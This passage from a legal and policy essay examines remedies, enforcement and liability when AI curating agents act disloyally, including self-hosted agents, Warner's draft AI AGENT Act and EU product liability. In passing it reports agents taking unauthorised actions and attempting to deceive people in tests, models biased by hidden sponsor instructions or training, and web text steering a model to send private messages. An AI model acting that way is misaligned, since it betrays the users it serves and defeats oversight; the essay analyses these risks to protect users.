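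Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help a user who can't get a case started. In American federal courts, claimants must allege facts that make their case plausible before they can demand the other side's documents. A user's suspicion about the morning briefing would not be enough, but an auditor's finding might be.

### Which remedies suit which harms?

Compensation covers the user's loss, so it works when the agent carelessly buries a pension letter and the teacher loses $4,000. It does little about an extra partner story, because the teacher can't put a dollar value on having read a slightly worse briefing.

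Rescission undoes a transaction. If the operator used the briefing to sell the teacher its own storage plan without disclosing its interest, the teacher could cancel the plan and get the money back. Rescission can't remedy a breach that only affected which articles the teacher read, because reading can't be undone.

Under an account of profits, the fiduciary must hand over what it gained, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Suppose the newspaper group pays the operator one cent each time one of its stories appears. If its stories make up 12% of the 40 items the head teacher sees each day, the operator earns $17.52 a year from the head teacher and about $17.5 million from a million similar users. Only $2.92 per user comes from the extra stories, but the operator would owe the whole $17.52 because every secret payment was a breach. American courts generally accept a reasonable estimate of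 the profit and resolve any remaining uncertainty against the wrongdoer.

A court can also make a fiduciary give up its fees. In *Burrow v. Arce* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that lawyers can forfeit fees for a clear and serious breach even if their clients don't prove a loss. On the same principle, a disloyal operator might have to refund part of its subscription fees.

Courts can remove a trustee, and a user can dismiss an operator by cancelling the service, but this is a real remedy only if the user can take the preference profile and records to a competitor. If an operator trained a model on private emails without permission, a regulator could order it to delete the model. In 2021, the FTC ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition systems it had built from users' pictures.

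For small, hidden and widespread harms, an account of profits works best because it is based on the operator's gain rather than each user's loss. But it won't deter an operator that expects to get away with the scheme. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the total bill would have to be about $88 million to make the $17.5 million scheme not worthwhile. Courts or regulators therefore need to impose penalties in addition to making the operator hand over its profits.

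### Who should bring the case?

Hardly anyone would sue over a loss of $17.52. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private suits alone can't hold operators to account, because users can't see the breaches and each user would typically lose very little.

A class action combines many small claims, but an operator's terms may require each user to arbitrate alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against customers who objected to paying about $30 in tax on a phone advertised as free. Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), members of a pension plan couldn't sue over alleged mismanagement because their own fixed payments were unaffected. The same reasoning could block suits under Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal, which uses pension law as its model. Some state courts have looser rules on injury.

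A regulator can demand contracts and hidden instructions without first finding an injured user. Warner's draft has the FTC enforce it and creates no private right to sue, although users and platforms could file complaints. In setting a fine, the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a ranking biased against a million users would be a million violations. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation, or more than $50 billion in this example, but courts must consider a company's ability to pay. They must also find that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was illegal.

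The draft would also require operators to register before using the platforms' official connections. The FTC could let them vouch for themselves at first, and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them. An operator that breached its duties could lose its registration, and platforms could then refuse its agents. According to CyberScoop, however, the FTC couldn't stop a platform from continuing to work with that operator.

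Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that an operator had complied with its duties. The FTC would then have to disprove compliance even though the operator holds most of the evidence, which reverses the approach of fiduciary law. Congress should at least remove the presumption when an operator withholds or destroys records.

The draft's rule on certifiers' independence is also weak. It bars a certifier from getting most of its revenue from any single operator or platform, but a certifier could still get a tenth from each of ten operators and depend entirely on the industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed.

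Consumer groups could check the certifiers' work. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* proposes independent audits and simulations, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for a neutral rating service. A group that opens accounts anonymously has little reason to please operators, though it can't force them to disclose the instructions they give their agents.

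Genasci Smith and colleagues would also make companies report incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and major, harmful departures from users' instructions. This requirement would cover a deleted inbox but probably not the biased feed, because no single partner story would count as an incident.

In the most practical arrangement, outside auditors would look for suspicious patterns, regulators would inspect the operators responsible, and users would receive the profits from a breach without having to sue. Private suits would remain useful for large individual losses such as the missed pension deadline. Warner's draft would not rule them out, because it overrides state law only where the two conflict.

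### Records that reveal what people read

The evidence needed to show that an operator was disloyal could also reveal private information about its users. A full record of the teacher's briefing would include letters from a fertility clinic, messages from a union and the political articles the teacher skipped. Nearly every American state has a law protecting the confidentiality of library records, and this record would reveal far more than a list of borrowed books.

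Police, an employer's lawyers or a former spouse might try to obtain an agent's records about a user. A lawsuit against the operator could also force it to keep the records against the user's wishes. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement might need them as evidence.

Warner's draft lets users direct their agent to delete its records. This protects their privacy, but an operator could destroy evidence against itself by encouraging everyone to choose automatic deletion when they sign up. Automatic deletion should be off by default, and the operator should explain what users would lose by turning it on.

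Operators can also keep much less than a full copy. For email, the record needs only a reference to each message and its score, because the original is usually still in the inbox. The operator could encrypt the detailed record with a key that only the user holds, and publish a fingerprint of it so that neither side could alter it unnoticed. It would also keep daily totals, such as how many partner stories it considered and how many it showed. Those totals would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of partner stories shown across a million users, without revealing what any one user read.

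Paired accounts avoid most of the problem because the people in them are invented. But they can't show what happened to the teacher's pension letter. Someone seeking compensation for a particular loss will usually have to let a court see part of the real record. The user should decide whether to unlock it, and the judge should limit disclosure to the messages in dispute.

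## Who is answerable when the agent runs on the user's own device?

Regulators and courts can pursue a disloyal operator because they can inspect its contracts, accounts and hidden instructions. But if the schoolteacher cancels a hosted service and sets up a self-hosted curating agent on a computer at home, that agent has no operator.

### A curator in the spare room

The teacher downloads an open-weight model, a file of several billion numbers, and a framework such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. The framework is a program that fetches new items each morning, gives them to the model with the teacher's preferences, and acts on the model's output. Add-ons by other developers connect it to the two email accounts and the newspapers. Bluesky is easier to connect than most social networks because it publishes posts in an open format that any software can read. The teacher also subscribes to a shared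 filter list, a file of scam senders and junk websites that volunteers update every few days.

People wanted something like this before language models could do it. Goodman cites Mike Masnick's 2019 essay *Protocols, Not Platforms*, which called for many competing filters instead of a few giant companies deciding what everyone sees.

No company sells places in the teacher's briefing, but other people still made many of the choices that shape it. The model learned in training which stories to treat as important and which outlets to treat as reliable. Open-weight models readily promoted sponsors when given hidden instructions to do so, but on the teacher's own device such instructions would have to come from the teacher, the framework or an add-on. A bias from training, such as the slight leniency that DeepSeek's models showed towards DeepSeek, is already in the model when the teacher downloads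 it, and nobody can find it by reading the model's weights.

The framework's defaults determine, for example, whether the agent asks before it deletes anything. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that OpenClaw's designers built it without safety or security guardrails. They also say that Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, without a built-in way to control what an agent may access. Later versions added one but left it optional, so some developers omit it.

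Add-ons can read whatever passes through them, and an update can change what they do. The developer of The Great Suspender, a popular browser extension, sold it to an unknown buyer in 2020, and Google disabled it the next year for containing malware. Chinese authorities cited malicious plugins as one reason for restricting OpenClaw in banks and government agencies.

The people who maintain filter lists can also acquire commercial interests. The company behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus lets through ads that meet its standards by default, and charges large advertisers for this. Users can turn the exception off if they know about it. The volunteers who list scam senders could make a similar deal with a marketing company.

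### Why fiduciary law struggles here

Fiduciary law applies when people entrust their affairs to someone else, and a user who runs the agent on their own device has not done so. Lange therefore limits his account to commercial services that a company hosts and maintains. He leaves open whether any duty for a locally run model would fall on the original developer, the person running it or nobody.

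Lange's rule that duties follow control places most of the duties on the teacher, who runs the agent on a device in the spare room. The developer chose the training goals, but Lange bases the duties on users' reliance on a company's continuing judgement, and a developer may never update the file after someone downloads it.

American investment law makes a similar distinction. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a publisher of investment newsletters didn't have to register as an investment adviser, because he sent the same general advice to every subscriber. An open-weight model is also the same for everyone who downloads it. It becomes personal only when the teacher adds a preference profile and two inboxes, which the developer never sees.

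### A duty to oneself

Senator Mark Warner's June draft of the AI AGENT Act defines a provider to include a user who runs an agent only on their own behalf. A teacher who runs an agent this way would therefore owe themselves duties of loyalty and care, and could not waive those duties, even by consent.

This gives the teacher no protection. If the agent buried a pension letter, the FTC could in theory penalise the teacher for failing to supervise the agent. The clause makes sense as a way to bring self-hosted agents into the system that gives agents access to platforms, but it also means the teacher would have to register with the FTC like any other provider.

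Some of the duties would still protect other people. The draft's definition of user data covers information linked to any specific person, so it includes the friend's email about her divorce. The teacher would have to keep that email reasonably secure and could not sell it. These duties to the friend make more sense than a duty to oneself.

The teacher may not be the only provider. The definition covers any entity that "operates or offers" an agent, and a group that publishes a framework arguably offers one. The group would then have to take reasonable measures to make every copy comply, although it can't see who has downloaded the software or how they have changed it.

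The clause may have survived in S. 5051, the version introduced in July. The bill from Senator Mark Warner's office is 25 pages long, like the draft, and cites much the same statutes, which suggests few changes but doesn't confirm that the clause remains. Davis Wright Tremaine says the introduced bill assumes that consumers will get their agents from outside providers, and the firm does not discuss people who run their own.

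Telephone regulation offers a better model. Goodman traces the Act's access rules to the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, which let Americans attach their own devices to the telephone network. The Federal Communications Commission later had manufacturers register their equipment, so a household could plug in an approved phone without proving that it was safe. Congress could likewise let publishers register a version of a framework and anyone run that version unaltered.

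A teacher who didn't want to register might have the agent work through an ordinary browser. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Perplexity's case favours self-hosted agents even more than it favoured Perplexity, because no company's server controls the agent's clicks. A platform could still object under its terms of service.

### Who could owe a duty?

A fiduciary claim is only useful against someone who has undertaken to serve the user and has some control over the agent. The user must also be able to find them and recover money from them. The table applies these tests to each person or group involved.

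| Candidate | Undertaking to the user | Control after installation | Can the user find them? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Rarely, since everyone gets the same file | None, unless the user installs a new version | Yes | Usually |
| Framework maintainer | Rarely, since licences usually offer the software "as is" | Some, through updates | Usually | Often not |
| Add-on author | Sometimes, in the add-on's description | A lot, if updates install themselves | Sometimes only a username | Rarely |
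| List maintainer | Often, to subscribers in general | A lot, each time the list changes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| User | Only to themselves | The most | Yes | Only to themselves |

Nobody passes all four tests. The model developer has the money but has usually promised nothing, and it has no control once the teacher has the file. An add-on author may have a lot of control but be impossible to sue.

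The list maintainer comes closest to doing a fiduciary's job. Every few days, the maintainer decides what to hide from thousands of subscribers, who rely on that judgement without checking it. The maintainer could answer, as in *Lowe*, that everyone gets the same list. That is a good argument against a duty to serve each subscriber's best interests, but a weak excuse for secretly taking money to leave a sender off the list. A narrow duty to refuse or disclose such payments would suit both list maintainers and add-on authors who can change their software remotely, and it would not burden honest volunteers.

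The teacher's own responsibility is mainly to outsiders. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. If the teacher's agent tried to deceive a stranger, the stranger might sue the teacher for setting it up carelessly.

Two common arrangements still involve an operator. If the teacher pays a local firm to maintain the computer and the firm can change the agent remotely, the firm has the kind of control that concerns Lange. A company also has that control if the framework runs at home but sends each email to the company's hosted model, because the company can alter the model overnight. The June draft doesn't say whether asking a hosted model to rank 400 items counts as a transfer of authority, which would need the user's specific permission.

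### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability may help because it depends on a defect in the product and requires no relationship of trust. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even if they were careful, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

The directive's introductory text, which Lexaris reproduces, treats software as a product whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and treats software developers as manufacturers. But "information" is not a product, so a maintainer could argue that a filter list is only information, like a printed list of bad restaurants.

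The larger gap concerns free software. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* sets out an exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption would normally cover a volunteer's add-on. But according to the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. An add-on that costs nothing but collects reading habits for advertisers could therefore fall within the directive.

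Open-weight models are harder to classify. The exemption describes software whose source code is open and which users may freely use, modify and redistribute. Some developers release a model's weights without the training code or data, and some licences restrict what people may do with the weights. Courts will have to decide whether a company is engaged in a commercial activity when it gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services.

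If a shop sells a computer with a free, volunteer-written agent already installed, the shop can be liable for defects in the agent, even though the volunteers are exempt. A person who installed the same agent themselves would have no one to sue.

The directive also limits which harms count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and contrasts this with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear losses caused by their AI agents. The directive covers some lost personal data, but it would not cover lesson plans, because it excludes data used for professional purposes, and it would not cover family photographs that the teacher could restore free from a backup. Nor would it cover the $4,000 that the teacher loses by missing a pension deadline, because that loss is purely financial.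 A court could also reduce an award if the teacher had ignored a security update.

The directive therefore covers only the part of the duty of care that concerns destructive malfunctions. It doesn't cover the duty of loyalty, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a briefing that favours one newspaper isn't unsafe.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue over carelessness, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Eight days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such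 rules back. Any new rules would be very hard to apply to self-hosted agents, because the person who suffered the loss would also be the one running the agent.

### False claims about free software

Consumer law can hold a developer answerable for lying about its agent, even when the software runs on the user's computer. If a company advertises that its agent "never sends your mail anywhere" and the agent uploads every message, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. This enforces honesty, which is part of loyalty, but only for the claims the company chose to make.

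The FTC Act also applies mainly to businesses, so a genuine charity that maintains a framework may be outside the FTC's authority. A heading in Warner's draft mentions nonprofit organisations, but the text below it extends the FTC's powers only to common carriers, such as telephone companies. If Congress wants the Act to cover nonprofit maintainers, it should say so in the text.

### Appointing a trustee

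The teacher could also hire someone who accepts a duty of loyalty. Richard Whitt, a lawyer who used to work on policy at Google, has proposed "digital trustmediaries", organisations that voluntarily accept fiduciary duties to the people whose digital lives they help manage. Whitt distinguishes a thin duty of loyalty, to have no conflicts of interest, from a thick one, to actively promote the client's interests.

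For a self-hosted agent, a trustmediary could choose the model, vet the add-ons, test each update before releasing it and keep its own filter list. The computer and the mail would stay in the teacher's house. The organisation would have given a written undertaking and would still control the parts it supplies, so a court could easily treat it as a fiduciary. It would then owe the teacher loyalty and care in choosing and maintaining the software. This arrangement wouldn't reveal a bias that the model's developer had hidden well, although a careful trustee would test for one.

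The organisation's weak point is money. If 2,000 households paid $5 a month, it would collect $120,000 a year. That might pay for one engineer but leave little to compensate people who missed pension deadlines, so the organisation would need insurance. It would also be tempted to take money from add-on authors who want approval, which even the thin duty would forbid. And the teacher might never sign up, because people who don't realise they are relying on strangers' choices have no reason to look for a trustee.

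### Certified parts

An independent tester could certify that one version of an add-on contains no advertising code and publish a digital fingerprint, so that the teacher could check that the downloaded file matches. This would be good evidence of loyalty and care for that version, but an update would need a new certificate.

An agent built from certified parts isn't necessarily trustworthy. Choosing one of 10 models, one of 5 frameworks and 3 of 40 add-ons gives 494,000 possible combinations, and nobody will test them all. A search tool and a mail tool that are harmless separately may become dangerous together if text on a web page can cause the model to send private messages to a stranger. Testers could instead certify a few popular combinations, much as a trustmediary would.

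### Logs and a second model

A company can rewrite its own records after a complaint, but not a log kept on the teacher's computer. The log also supports the duty of care by letting the teacher trace a missing email to a rule, an add-on or the model's score. But an add-on with access to the whole computer could alter the log, so the framework should write it somewhere that add-ons can't reach. The teacher can't tell from the log why the model gave an email a low score, and the log is of limited use as evidence if there is nobody to sue.

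The head teacher could have a second model check the 460 items the filter discards each day, which include 15 important ones a year. If the second model overlooks 10% of those 15, only 1.5 a year would still be missed. If the two models share most of their blind spots and the second overlooks 80%, 12 would still be missed. A model from a different developer is the better choice, though it may still make some of the same mistakes because developers sometimes train models on each other's output.

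Checking also takes time. If the second model wrongly flags 1% of the discarded items, the head teacher has to review about 1,700 false alarms a year, or nearly five a day, to recover at most 15 important messages. That may be worth doing for legal and medical letters but hardly for newsletters.

Self-hosting allows a much better test of loyalty than reading the log. Exposing a bias as small as the newspaper group's takes about 380 of the teacher's ten-item mornings. If the computer saved everything that arrived on those mornings, it could rank the items once as they came and again with the publishers' names swapped. At one second per item, ranking 400 items for each of the 380 mornings twice would take about three and a half days. If the agent consistently favored one publisher's name regardless of the article, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

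Few teachers would test a model themselves, but only one person needs to, because everyone who downloads the same version has an identical file. A university's test therefore applies to all of them, and the developer can't change the file afterwards or recognise the tester's account. A test might still miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances.

### Does self-hosting need a duty at all?

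Supporters of self-hosting can argue that it removes the reason for a duty of loyalty. No company earns money from the teacher, and the teacher, unlike the beneficiary of a trust, holds both the property and the records. A user who dislikes a default can change it or switch to someone else's modified version. Volunteers might also stop publishing their work if they faced heavy duties, which would leave people dependent on the large companies that fiduciary duties were supposed to restrain.

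Users who run the agent on their own device control something they can't inspect, because they have all the model's weights but can't tell what any of them does. Most people also accept default settings and add-ons without reading the code, and trust that somebody else has read it. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. A contributor known only as Jia Tan had put it there after spending about two years winning the trust of a volunteer maintainer. Freund found it because logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The software's openness allowed him to find the cause, but the discovery also depended on luck.

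Self-hosting users are vulnerable, as the reply says, but that doesn't make every supplier a fiduciary. Drivers can't inspect their car's braking software either, and the law protects them with safety rules and bans on false claims. Model developers should face the same kinds of rules, and should also have to disclose any commercial or political preference they deliberately trained into a model. The narrow duty about secret payments should apply to people who keep changing the agent after installation. Volunteers who only publish code should owe no fiduciary duty for it.

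The case for a fuller duty returns when someone hosts an agent for another person. Suppose the teacher's father has failing eyesight, and the teacher sets up a second agent on the home computer to read him a short list of his mail each morning. Warner's clause on personal use would not cover this, since the teacher is no longer acting only for themselves. Agency law doesn't require payment, so the teacher could owe the father loyalty and care as an unpaid agent. If the teacher expects to inherit and tells the software to hide appeals from the father's favourite charities, the father has a good claim that the teacher was disloyal, even though no advertiser or technology company is involved.
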